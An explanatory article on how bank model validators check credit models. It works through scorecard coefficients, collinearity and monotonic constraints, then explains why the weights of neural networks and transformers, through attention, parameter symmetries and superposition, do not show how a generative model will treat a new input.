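# Why a generative model's weights do not show a validator how it will behave, and what is used instead

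## What does a bank's model validator have to show?

Supervised validation is the independent checking of a model inside a firm that answers to a financial regulator, usually a bank or an insurer. Practitioners usually call it "model validation". "Supervised" refers to the regulator, not to supervised learning, which means training a model on labelled examples. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, catch fraud and work out how much capital they need against losses. An error in one can cost a great deal of money, and an error in a lending model also harms the people the bank wrongly turns down. Validation is part of model risk management, a firm's rules for building, checking, using and monitoring its models to limit the harm from their errors.

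Validation routines suit models whose workings a validator can read. Firms now also use generative models, which produce text or other content, especially the large language models that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. A validator can have every number inside such a model and still not know how it will respond to the next customer.

### Who checks, and what follows

Three US bank regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes plain spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. A bank can still have many models to check. The trade publication Risk.net covered 44 banks in its 2026 benchmarking study *Model Risk*. It found that some teams look after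 25 to 74 models, and that one very large US bank has between 2,500 and 4,999.

Model risk guidelines from five countries expect the people who validate a model to be independent of those who developed it, according to a review in *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Developers can still do some of the checking. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024), which draws on more than a decade of bank practice, recommends that they start while they build the model, provided that someone independent reviews the work afterwards.

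Inside the bank, the validator's findings matter most to the person or committee that approves models for use. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, expects that person or committee to make sure the firm acts when a validator calls for a model to be repaired or redeveloped, according to a summary by the accounting firm KPMG (2023). Some banks have permission to calculate their required capital with their own models, and under the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023) the regulator's own review of those models is based on the assessment of the firm's independent validation. International standards similarly require insurers' capital models to be conceptually sound, fit for purpose and good at prediction, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report.

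When a model does badly in validation, banks usually send it back for repair. The Federal Reserve says they generally consider adjusting it, recalibrating it (refitting its numbers, typically to newer data) or redeveloping it. If a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, it can limit the use or watch the results more closely. The PRA warned in a 2022 consultation that model risk can lead to financial loss and to restrictions on a firm's business. Practice is looser than the rules suggest. Risk.net reported in *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* that many banks have no documented plan for the failure of a Tier 1 model (their most important class), and that even some large lenders decide case by case how to escalate breaches once a model is running.

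### The parts of a validation

To assess conceptual soundness, a validator checks whether a model's design, data and assumptions make sense for its use. In consumer credit, a validator might check that a higher income improves an applicant's score when everything else stays the same. Sudjianto and Zhang give a subtler example. Where a customer lives may correlate with default, but the link may turn out not to be causal after accounting for income and credit history, and the validator should then ask why the model includes the address. The Federal Reserve now accepts that for some models a review of the theory may be less practical than other evidence, such as measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models.

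Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. If a lender's model gave a group of borrowers a 3% chance of default, the validator counts how many of them defaulted.

Ongoing monitoring repeats the comparison after a model goes live, because customers, products and markets change. A lender that starts to sell loans through a phone app may attract applicants with less regular incomes than the borrowers in its old data, and its model may rank these applicants badly even if it ranked the earlier borrowers well.

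Effective challenge is a condition on all of this work more than a separate test. The Federal Reserve uses the term for critical analysis by objective experts who know enough to find the faults, are independent enough to report them and have enough standing in the firm to get them fixed. In its 2011 guidance, now replaced, it said effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Risk.net's article *From gatekeeper to coach* gives an example from consumer credit. A large bank had moved its lending decisions onto opaque machine learning models, and a model risk manager there pointed out that fair lending rules require a bank to tell declined applicants why it turned them down.

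Guidelines typically have firms rate each model's risk by the importance of its use, its complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs and its possible effect on customers, then validate the riskier models more thoroughly and more often. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that an opaque model in a sensitive area will probably get a high risk rating, so firms are expected to give the fullest explanations for models that are the hardest to explain.

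A validator uses all these parts to judge how the model will handle cases that have not yet arisen. Outcomes analysis examines old loans as evidence about future applicants. Some of what a validator has to show covers every possible applicant. Sudjianto and Zhang give one such requirement: a small change in a customer's income should not dramatically change the assessment of that customer's creditworthiness unless something else, such as debt, has also changed a lot. Past cases alone cannot establish this, however many there are, so the validator also needs some understanding of how the model works. Models differ enormously in how well they can be understood.

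### A scorecard and a language model

A scorecard is a credit model that adds up points for a few named facts about an applicant, such as income, time in the current job and missed payments. Lenders usually fit it by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event such as default. The scorecard multiplies each named input by a number called a coefficient, and there may be only a dozen of these. The sign of each coefficient shows whether a higher value of that input raises or lowers the score.

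A large language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and converts them into numbers. It puts those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A bank might use such a model to read a letter from a borrower who asks for more time to repay, and to write a summary or a draft reply.

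The model's weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training fixes them, and they stay the same from one letter to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way, and they vary with the input. For example, suppose a single unit has two weights, 0.5 and −1, and uses a common rule called the rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive result and replaces a negative one with zero. Inputs of 8 and 3 give 4 − 3 = 1, so the activation is 1. With the same weights, inputs of 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 = −2, so the activation is 0.

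OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. Reading them at one per second without a break would take more than 5,500 years. No weight is labelled "income" or "missed payments", because the model's inputs are tokens rather than named facts about a person.

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same letter can produce different replies on different days, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note. This complicates testing, but it is not the main difficulty, since a firm can set the software to choose the most likely token every time. Outcomes analysis can also be harder than it is for a credit model. A bank can check a default prediction against what happened to the loan, but for some uses of generative models, according to Singapore's financial regulator, banks may struggle to find a ready-made right answer to compare the output with.

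The three US agencies exclude generative AI from their 2026 guidance, saying it is new and changing fast, but they still expect a bank to use its own risk management to decide what controls the technology needs. One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks and noted in a November framework for its examiners that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation (OCC, 2026).

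### Explaining an output and understanding a mechanism

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why it recommended accepting a particular credit application. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at the output. On these definitions, an inherently interpretable model is also explainable, but an explainable model is not necessarily interpretable, because a firm may be able to give reasons for a model's output without being able to follow the computation behind it. Both are matters of degree, so a supervisor may have to accept that a model is explainable only "to a certain extent".

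The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for AI risk, now under revision, that many companies use. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) reverses the BIS paper's use of "explainability" and "interpretability". In the NIST chapter, explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did and what the decision means to the user. A bank that describes its model as "explainable but not interpretable" therefore makes nearly opposite claims to readers of the two documents. The BIS definitions are more useful for validation because they were written with financial regulators in mind.

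### What full knowledge of the numbers leaves open

The central question about generative models is one of interpretability in the BIS sense, namely what a validator who knows every weight, and the exact arithmetic that combines them, can infer about how the model will treat a new input. The validator can run the model on a given letter and read off the probabilities, but the next borrower's letter does not exist yet, and no bank could run every letter a borrower might write. The validator wants to know in advance, for instance, whether a mention of illness or a foreign-sounding name would change the summary that reaches the loan officer.

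People often confuse this question with two others, partly because they use "black box" for all three. One is commercial secrecy. Most banks lack the money or computing power to build a large language model, so they license one from a vendor, which may withhold the code, data or method. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and attributed this to third-party models. A bank must still check a model it buys. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), a supervisory statement that has since been updated, covers vendors' models as well as a bank's own. This secrecy depends on contracts and disclosure rules, and a vendor could end it by handing over the files.

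Validators of language models also often lack information about the training data. The validator of a credit model can check the loan records it was built on and count, for example, how many lack an income figure. A language model's training text is comparable in size to the internet, and developers often disclose little about what they collected or how they trained on it. Better records would help, and the European Union's code of practice for model providers includes a documentation form for this sort of purpose. But such records only describe what went into the model, so a validator would still have to work out what the model learned from it.

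Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A bank that runs one of these models on its own computers can let its validator inspect the weights without going through a vendor, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that it is still hard to assess how such a model will behave in future or where its limits lie. A vendor can also keep a scorecard secret, which leaves the bank just as unable to assess it. But once the vendor discloses the dozen coefficients and the applicant facts they apply to, the validator can work out how the scorecard will treat any applicant.

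## What does the sign of a scorecard coefficient tell a validator?

Suppose a lender has fitted a scorecard with only two inputs, the number of payments an applicant has missed and the applicant's annual income in thousands of dollars:

log-odds of default = −3 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.02 × income

The odds of default are the chance of default divided by the chance of no default, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and one missed payment has log-odds of −3 + 0.8 − 1 = −3.2. Raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives odds of about 0.041, and dividing 0.041 by 1.041 gives a default probability of about 3.9%. A second missed payment raises the log-odds to −2.4 and the probability to about 8.3%.

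| Income | No missed payments | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 3.2% | 6.9% | 14.2% |
| $50,000 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 8.3% |
| $100,000 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.2% |

Each missed payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2, for every applicant. The change in probability varies between applicants: the second missed payment adds 4.4 percentage points at an income of $50,000 and 7.3 at $20,000. Dividing the two coefficients (0.8 ÷ 0.02 = 40) shows that one missed payment offsets $40,000 of income, so an applicant earning $100,000 with two missed payments has the same 3.2% probability as one earning $20,000 with none.

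Lenders usually convert log-odds into points, with more points for safer applicants. The documentation for toad, a software package for building scorecards, gives a typical scale on which the score rises by 20 points whenever the odds of repayment double. Each unit of log-odds is then worth 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.85 points, so a missed payment lowers the score by about 23 points and an extra $10,000 of income adds about 6. If the lender also sets 600 points at odds of 50 to 1, the applicant earning $50,000 scores 602.5 with a clean record, 579.5 with one missed payment and 556.4 with two. The online textbook *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard* describes this kind of model as still the workhorse of retail credit, partly because lenders can easily explain it to rejected applicants.

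### Why one sign covers every applicant

When two applicants differ only in how many payments they have missed, the −3 and the income terms cancel when we subtract one log-odds from the other, leaving 0.8 times the difference in missed payments. The applicant with more missed payments therefore has the higher log-odds. That applicant also has the higher probability of default, because the formula that turns log-odds into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−log-odds), gives a higher probability whenever the log-odds are higher. This holds at every income, including incomes that no past borrower has had, because the income terms cancel whatever the income is. With a dozen inputs, the other eleven terms cancel in the same way.

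The proof depends on three properties of the scorecard. First, its inputs have names. If an input were an unlabelled number that a program had computed from a bank statement, the subtraction would still work, but the validator would not know what a rise in that number meant about a customer. Second, the effects of its inputs add up, which is why income cancels. Third, the predicted probability always rises with the score. If it rose and then fell, an extra missed payment could raise one applicant's predicted risk and lower another's.

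In logistic regression, the predicted probability always rises with the weighted sum of the inputs, but later processing can break this relationship. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) proposes fitting a cubic curve to convert a new score to the scale of an existing one. A cubic curve can turn downwards, so a validator would need to check that it only rises over the range of scores in use.

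The sign of a coefficient shows the direction of one input's effect, but it isn't enough to determine how two applicants who differ in several ways will rank. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) studies the effect of keeping only the signs of the coefficients and dropping their sizes. In its example of credit card default, three conditions have fitted coefficients of size 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4, which become 5, 3 and 1 points on a scorecard and one point each in a simple tally. An applicant who meets only the 5-point condition scores higher on the scorecard than an applicant who meets the other two, by 5 to 4, but lower in the tally, by 1 to 2. Dropping the sizes preserves the ranking only if the two versions of the score stay closely aligned across the applicants the lender sees.

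### Rejecting a wrong sign

A validator can write down the expected sign of each coefficient before looking at the fitted model. Suppose the coefficient on missed payments is −0.3. By the proof above, the scorecard would treat every applicant as safer for each payment missed, so the validator can send the model back without running it on any cases.

Bankers and supervisors both expect this kind of check. *The impact of pre-selected variance inflation factor thresholds* (de Jongh, de Jongh and colleagues, 2015), a study of scorecards at Standard Bank in South Africa, notes that a developer would be reluctant to keep a variable whose coefficient "does not make business sense". European Union law requires the risk estimates that banks use to calculate their capital to be "plausible and intuitive". In its guide to the models that produce these estimates, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026)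 asks for extra explanation tools when the relation between a machine learning model's inputs and its output is not straightforward, but it does not count logistic regression as machine learning for this purpose.

Developers can also rule out wrong signs while they fit the model. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) shows how to restrict chosen coefficients to be non-negative or non-positive, and notes that correct prior knowledge of the signs may make a model more accurate and easier to understand.

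For almost three decades, US bank examiners had guidance written specifically for scorecards, the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). If a variable put a legally protected group at a disadvantage, the OCC would accept it without further scrutiny only when it was statistically related to loan performance and had "an understandable relationship" to the individual applicant's creditworthiness. The guidance also set out a fair lending rule on age: a statistically sound scorecard could use age, but it could not treat an applicant aged 62 or over less favourably on that basis than anyone younger. A validator with a table of the points for each age band could check that the scorecard obeyed this rule for every applicant. The OCC withdrew the 1997 guidance in April 2026 through its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew its 2011 guidance on model risk.

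### When the data cannot settle the sign

If a scorecard has only one input, a validator can predict the sign of its coefficient by comparing the averages for defaulters and other borrowers. Owen and Roediger (2014), in *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient*, proved that if defaulters have missed more payments on average, the coefficient on missed payments must be positive, even if the data are skewed or contain outliers. The proof assumes that the two groups overlap, as they nearly always do in credit data. The guarantee is weaker with several inputs. If each coefficient is multiplied by the difference in averages for its input (defaulters minus other borrowers), the sum of the results must be positive. At least one coefficient must therefore have the same sign as its difference in averages, but any particular coefficient may not.

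Such a disagreement is often legitimate, because a coefficient compares applicants who are alike on all the other inputs. It becomes a problem when inputs are collinear, meaning that the data contain hardly any applicants who are alike on one input and different on another.

Suppose every past customer had a credit limit of $2,000. The lender records utilisation, the share of the limit in use, in tenths, and the balance in hundreds of dollars. A customer who owes $1,000 has a utilisation of 5 and a balance of 10, and for every customer the balance is twice the utilisation. A model with coefficients of 1 on utilisation and 0 on balance gives this customer a score of 5. A model with coefficients of 3 and −1 gives 15 − 10, which is also 5. The two models give the same score to every customer in the data, so they fit equally well by any measure, and the sign on balance is arbitrary.

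The models give different scores once the lender changes its limits. A new customer who owes $1,000 on a limit of $10,000 has a utilisation of 1 and a balance of 10. The model with coefficients of 1 and 0 gives 1, and the model with 3 and −1 gives −7, a far lower risk. The validator can read from the signs exactly how each model will treat this customer, but not whether a higher balance makes default more or less likely.

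Real inputs are rarely perfect copies of each other, but near-copies cause similar trouble. De Jongh and colleagues simulated defaults that depended on five inputs, each with a true coefficient of 1, and made two of the inputs almost identical, with a correlation of 0.995. Over 100 simulated samples of 250 cases, the estimates for those two inputs averaged close to 1, but their standard deviations were 2.8 and 2.5. If the estimates follow a bell curve, roughly a third of them had the wrong sign. A validator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem, because the full model scored 0.953 at ranking new cases, against 0.952 for a model without the near-copies. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

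More data helps. In the same simulations, the estimates became fairly stable at 10,000 cases, though de Jongh and colleagues found that samples with few defaults had to be larger. *Explanation of multicollinearity using the decomposition theorem of ordinary linear regression models* (2021) found that signs also flipped less often in ordinary linear regression as samples grew. On Standard Bank's own data, with 335,523 accounts, the uncertainty in the coefficients was small and rose steeply only in subsamples with fewer than about 400 defaults. The bank had been discarding inputs that overlapped even moderately with others, which left 21 inputs and a Gini statistic (a measure of how well a model ranks good accounts above bad) of 0.814. A looser rule left 38 inputs and a Gini of 0.829, and the bank accepted the advice to loosen its rule. No amount of data would help with the $2,000 credit limits,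 however, because both models would fit a million more customers with the same limit equally well.

### Signs that are right about the model and wrong about borrowers

A coefficient also absorbs the effects of inputs that the developer left out. When de Jongh and colleagues dropped the two near-copies from their simulated model, the coefficients on the two inputs they had copied rose from 1 to about 3. Both signs stayed the same in that case, but leaving out an input can also reverse a sign. Suppose each loan an applicant already has truly adds 0.3 to the log-odds of default, and each extra $1,000 of income subtracts 0.02, as in the scorecard above. Suppose also that people with one more loan earn $25,000 more on average, because lenders prefer well-paid customers. If the scorecard leaves out income, the coefficient on existing loans will be roughly 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The scorecard will then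 give better scores to applicants with more loans, and a larger sample will make the wrong sign look more certain.

The coefficients also do not show whether an input is a proxy for a trait the lender may not legally use. The OCC's 1997 guidance gave the example of a bank with a separate scorecard for Spanish speakers. The OCC said it would scrutinise such a bank because people whose main language is Spanish are likely to be of Hispanic origin. Yet every sign in both scorecards might be sensible. An input can also seem neutral, have a plausible sign and still mostly affect one group. To detect this, a validator needs data on who the applicants are. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) used such data to evaluate whether the factors in credit scores affected parts of the population differently.

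The records are a further source of error because they show repayment only for applicants the lender accepted. Suppose 4% of applicants with no missed payments would default, and 20% of those with three. The lender accepts everyone with a clean record. Of the applicants with three missed payments, it accepts only the few who have large savings, and 2% of these default. The data do not include savings. Among accepted borrowers, those with three missed payments default less often than those with none, so by Owen and Roediger's theorem, a scorecard fitted to missed payments alone must have a negative coefficient. If the lender used this scorecard to judge all applicants, it would favor the people it had been right to reject. According to the 1997 guidance, such exceptions can arise when staff override a score because an applicant has large deposits or good collateral that the model does not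 take into account.

Even a sign that was right may rest on old evidence. The OCC noted that the quality of newly accepted borrowers normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to show, so a developer has to use data on people who applied years earlier. In an example the OCC gave, a score of 200 once meant 60 good accounts for each bad one and later meant only 30. Higher scores still meant safer borrowers, so a validator who checked only directions would have missed that the rate of bad accounts had roughly doubled.

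In all of these cases the validator's proof still holds, because it is only about how the scorecard treats applicants, not why people default. A validator who knows the business can often spot an implausible sign, so omitted inputs and selective samples are more dangerous when they produce a sign that looks plausible.

### When one input no longer has one coefficient

A developer who wants the effect of one input to depend on another can add an interaction term, usually the product of the two. Suppose the scorecard gains the term −0.01 × missed payments × income, with income in thousands of dollars. A missed payment now changes the log-odds by 0.8 − 0.01 × income. That is 0.3 at an income of $50,000, zero at $80,000 and −0.2 at $100,000, so the positive coefficient on missed payments no longer shows that a missed payment always raises the log-odds. Because the effect changes linearly with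 income, the validator can still determine its direction by checking the lowest and highest incomes the lender will accept. If missed payments interact with several inputs, the validator sets each of them to whichever end of its range makes the effect lowest. If the result is still positive, a missed payment raises the log-odds for everyone within those ranges.

Some requirements depend on the relative sizes of coefficients as well as their signs. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) uses credit data that count payments 30–59 days late, 60–89 days late and 90 or more days late. Each count should raise the predicted risk, and longer delays should raise it more than shorter ones. Otherwise a customer who is 50 days late could improve a score by waiting two more weeks. In a plain scorecard, a validator can check this by comparing the three coefficients. The paper also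 shows a model with interactions in which each count raised the predicted risk, but longer delays did not always raise it more than shorter ones for customers with more than one late payment.

An additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve. The log-odds are a starting value plus one curve for income, one for missed payments and so on, and the validator reads a plot for each input. Many scorecards are similar, because developers sort an input such as income into bands and give each band its own points. When two applicants differ in only one input, subtracting their log-odds still cancels the curves for all the other inputs. If the curve for missed payments never falls, more missed payments never lower any applicant's predicted risk. If the curve for age falls until 45 and then rises, it has no single sign, but the validator can still read which of any two ages has the higher predicted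 risk.

Sudjianto and Zhang describe a version that adds a surface for some pairs of inputs. The validator has to read each surface together with the curves for its two inputs, because an input's curve may slope up while the surface slopes down. A dozen inputs make 66 possible pairs, so developers who want a readable model keep only a few.

Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which sorts applicants by a series of questions such as "more than two missed payments?" and adds an amount to the score that depends on the answers. Missed payments have no coefficient of their own, since they may appear in hundreds of trees and in combination with any other input. Sudjianto and Zhang explain that in some versions each end point of a tree holds a small linear formula. A validator can add up the formulas that apply to one applicant and read exact coefficients from the total,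 but these hold only for applicants who follow the same path through every tree.

A monotonic constraint restores a general answer about direction. The developer gives the software a list with +1 for each input that may only raise the predicted risk, −1 for each that may only lower it and 0 for the rest. While it builds a tree, the software typically rejects any split that would go the wrong way and limits the values further down the branches so that later splits cannot undo the earlier ones. If no tree lowers the risk when missed payments go up, neither does their sum. Provided the software works as described, the validator can read the direction from the list, for all applicants at once. (Researchers have also developed ways to check or force directions in neural networks.)

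*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared the accuracy of boosted trees trained with and without monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets, using three software libraries. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The constraints lowered AUC by between about zero and 2.9%, and by at most about 0.2% on the two largest datasets. The largest losses were on a dataset of about 10,500 records on Polish companies, with constraints on 41 of its 64 inputs, where the error in the predicted probabilities also grew by about 13%. A large consumer lender can therefore guarantee the direction of an input's effect with almost no loss of accuracy.

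The guarantee is still much weaker than a scorecard coefficient's. A coefficient of 0.8 means that a missed payment multiplies everyone's odds by 2.2. A constraint of +1 means only that a missed payment never lowers the predicted risk, so it might triple the odds for one applicant and leave another's unchanged. The guarantee also covers only constrained inputs. Koklev left inputs with an ambiguous effect unconstrained and recommends the same for inputs such as age, which may have a U-shaped effect. In the dataset of more than a million peer-to-peer loans, only three of the eight inputs had a constraint.

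A constraint also does not show that the chosen direction is correct. When Koklev deliberately reversed the signs for one of the libraries, the average loss of AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, with a maximum of 21.2%. A validator would notice losses of that size. But on the smallest dataset, with 300 test cases, Koklev could not distinguish the harm from chance, so a small lender could force the wrong direction and see nothing unusual in its accuracy figures. The right direction has to come from someone who understands lending, and they can supply it only for inputs with a meaningful order. More missed payments are worse than fewer, but loan purposes have no natural order, and the libraries do not support constraints on such categories.

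## Why do a generative model's weights not show how it treats an input?

The difficulty already appears in a neural network small enough to check by hand. This one has two inputs, x and z, and two hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output:

f(x, z) = ReLU(x + z − 1) − ReLU(x − z)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit described earlier, replaces negative numbers with zero. The first unit multiplies both inputs by 1 and adds −1, a fixed number known as its bias. The second multiplies x by 1 and z by −1. The output is the first unit's activation minus the second's, so the outgoing weights are 1 and −1.

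Let x lie between 0 and 1. When z is 1, the first unit gives x and the second gives zero, so the output is x and rises one for one with it. When z is 0, the first unit gives zero and the second gives x, so the output is −x and falls one for one. The weights are the same in both cases, so none of them can carry the sign of x's effect. The sign depends on which units are on, meaning which have a positive result before ReLU:

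| First unit | Second unit | Output | Effect of raising x by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x + z − 1 | +0.1 |
| off | on | z − x | −0.1 |
| on | on | 2z − 1 | none |
| off | off | 0 | none |

A validator can't find a reliable coefficient for x by multiplying the weights along each path from x to the output and adding the results. The path through the first unit gives 1 × 1 = 1 and the path through the second gives 1 × −1 = −1, so the sum is zero. A coefficient of zero would mean that x never affects the output, which is true only in the last two rows.

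Even if the inputs had clear names, the network would still lack the scorecard's second property, that the effects of the inputs add up. A scorecard with an interaction term lacks it too, but the validator only had to check that scorecard at the lowest and highest incomes, while this network has four cases to work through. In a network with enough inputs, each extra unit can double the number of cases, so 30 units can produce about a billion.

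Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that nobody can conclusively attribute a deep neural network's output to combinations of its inputs, because thousands of weights interact non-linearly. The toy network is also non-linear, but its four cases account for its output exactly, so non-linearity is an obstacle only when the network is also large.

### Different weights, the same function

Suppose we multiply the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The unit now contributes 0.1 × ReLU(10x + 10z − 10). With x = 0.8 and z = 1, the original unit contributes 0.8 and the rescaled one contributes 0.1 × 8, which is also 0.8. They agree on every other input too, because multiplying a number by 10 before ReLU has the same effect as multiplying by 10 afterwards. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026)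 gives the rule for any positive multiplier. The weight on x could be 1, 10 or a millionth, so its size alone does not show how much x matters.

Hidden units within a layer can also be reordered without changing the network's output, as long as each unit keeps its weights. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 3,072 hidden units each, and the number of possible orders for just one of these layers has more than 9,000 digits. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that the counts for the separate layers multiply. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) reports that reordering works for all alternatives to ReLU, although rescaling fails for some.

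The two scorecards in the credit-limit example agreed only on past customers, but rescaled or reordered networks give the same output for every possible input, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

A validator could remove much of this ambiguity by adopting a convention, such as scaling every unit to a standard size and sorting the units. That would make two networks easier to compare, but it would not show the direction of an input's effect. In the toy network, rescaling leaves the products along the two paths at 1 and −1, which still add up to zero.

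### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes the arithmetic of a transformer. Suppose a bank gives a transformer a borrower's letter containing the sentence "I have not missed a payment since March", asks whether the borrower has fallen behind, and takes the next token, "Yes" or "No", as the answer.

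The software first splits the text into tokens, here roughly one per word. A scorecard would have received the number of missed payments, because someone had already filled in that field from the customer's records. The transformer receives the words, and no single word contains that fact. The borrower could also have written "Every instalment since spring went out on time" or "My last late payment was in February", each of which shares only one word with the original sentence. The transformer's inputs therefore lack the scorecard's first property, named inputs, even before the model does any multiplication.

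The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. These numbers are weights, because training sets them. They are the closest thing in the model to named coefficients, since each token, such as "missed", has its own list. But the model starts from the same list for "missed" in "I have missed a payment", "I have not missed a payment" and "I missed your call". The individual numbers have no fixed meaning either. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that a developer could apply a linear transformation to every embedding and undo it in the weights that come next, which would change the numbers but not how the model behaves. Patterns across the whole list can carry meaning. For example, taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". Researchers found such patterns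 by comparing words, since no single number shows them.

Next, the model mixes information between tokens, a step called attention. It multiplies each token's list by three tables of weights to get three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. To score a pair of tokens, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, and adds up the results. It turns each token's scores into proportions that add up to 1, then gives the token a mixture of values in those proportions. The mixture includes only the token's own value and those of earlier tokens.

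Suppose the scores for the token "missed" are 0 for "I", 0 for "have", 2 for "not" and 1 for "missed". The model raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, so "not" supplies 61% of the mixture, "missed" 22%, and "I" and "have" 8% each. If the borrower leaves out "not" and the other scores stay the same, "missed" supplies 58% and the other two 21% each, although the model's weights have not changed.

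Attention removes the scorecard's second property, because the effect of one token depends on the others. It resembles a scorecard with an interaction term for every pair of inputs. GPT-2 repeats the attention calculation 144 times with different weights, so for a sentence of eight tokens it computes 5,184 proportions, none of which is a weight. Even the signs of the weights in the query and key tables are arbitrary. If a developer reversed every sign in a matching pair of these tables, the two minus signs would cancel in every score, and the model would behave exactly as before.

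The model adds each mixture to the token's existing list, and every later step adds its result to the same running total. Barez and colleagues write the final list as the embedding plus a contribution from each step. This is a sum, like a scorecard's, but the scorecard's other terms cancelled only because they stayed the same. In a transformer, changing one token can change the contribution of every later step, so little cancels.

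After attention, each token's list goes through a feed-forward layer, a larger version of the toy network. The layer multiplies the list by weights, adds biases, applies ReLU or a similar function, and multiplies again. GPT-2 has 36,864 hidden units in total. Which of them are on depends on the letter, so a mention of illness may raise a later number in the network for one letter and lower it for another.

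At the end, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula it used for attention. A token's probability also depends on the other tokens' scores, so it can fall even when the token's own score rises. The model therefore lacks the scorecard's third property, that the predicted probability always rises with the score. Suppose "Yes" scores 2, "No" scores 1 and no other token has a real chance, which gives "Yes" a probability of 73%. If a change to the letter raises both scores to 3, the probability of "Yes" falls to 50%.

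For a yes-or-no answer, a validator can get around this by tracking the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". A summary is harder because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next token, so a different word near the start can change everything after it.

### More concepts than units

Although no single weight corresponds to "income", a hidden unit might. If a unit were on exactly when a letter mentioned income, a validator could follow the weights that lead out of it. Researchers have found some units that activate for a single concept, but many units in language models activate for several unrelated concepts.

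The best-known explanation is superposition. A network can represent a concept as a direction, a fixed pattern of activations across several units. If the network has more concepts than units, the directions can overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which stores two concepts in one number. For borrowers' letters, the number might be +1 if a letter mentions illness, −1 if it mentions divorce and 0 if it mentions neither. The next layer can recover illness by applying ReLU to the number, and divorce by reversing the sign first.

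The method fails when a letter mentions both, because +1 and −1 cancel and the letter looks as if it mentions neither. If 5% of letters mention illness and 5% mention divorce, independently of each other, this happens in one letter in 400. Storing only illness and assuming that no letter mentions divorce would be wrong for one letter in 20. Sharing a single number therefore produces fewer errors when both concepts are rare. But any weight that multiplies this number affects how the model treats illness and divorce, in opposite directions.

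Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks can learn in training to store more features than they have dimensions. They gave a network five features of made-up data to store in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Larger networks have more room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of units. The researchers warned that it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

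In more recent work closer to real language, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 hidden units in a layer to be on at once. This pushed each unit to specialise. One, for instance, activated for loud noises. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 units to imitate one of these layers. Each unit in the smaller layer combined about 150 of the original ones, and one mixed four unrelated concepts, including parts of the body and expressions of time. The experiment shows that compression produces mixed units in a tiny model of real text, but not that it is their main cause in the models banks use.

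There are other possible causes of a unit activating for more than one concept. A network might store illness and divorce as two directions at right angles, with no overlap, but at 45 degrees to its units. Each unit would then activate for both. Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

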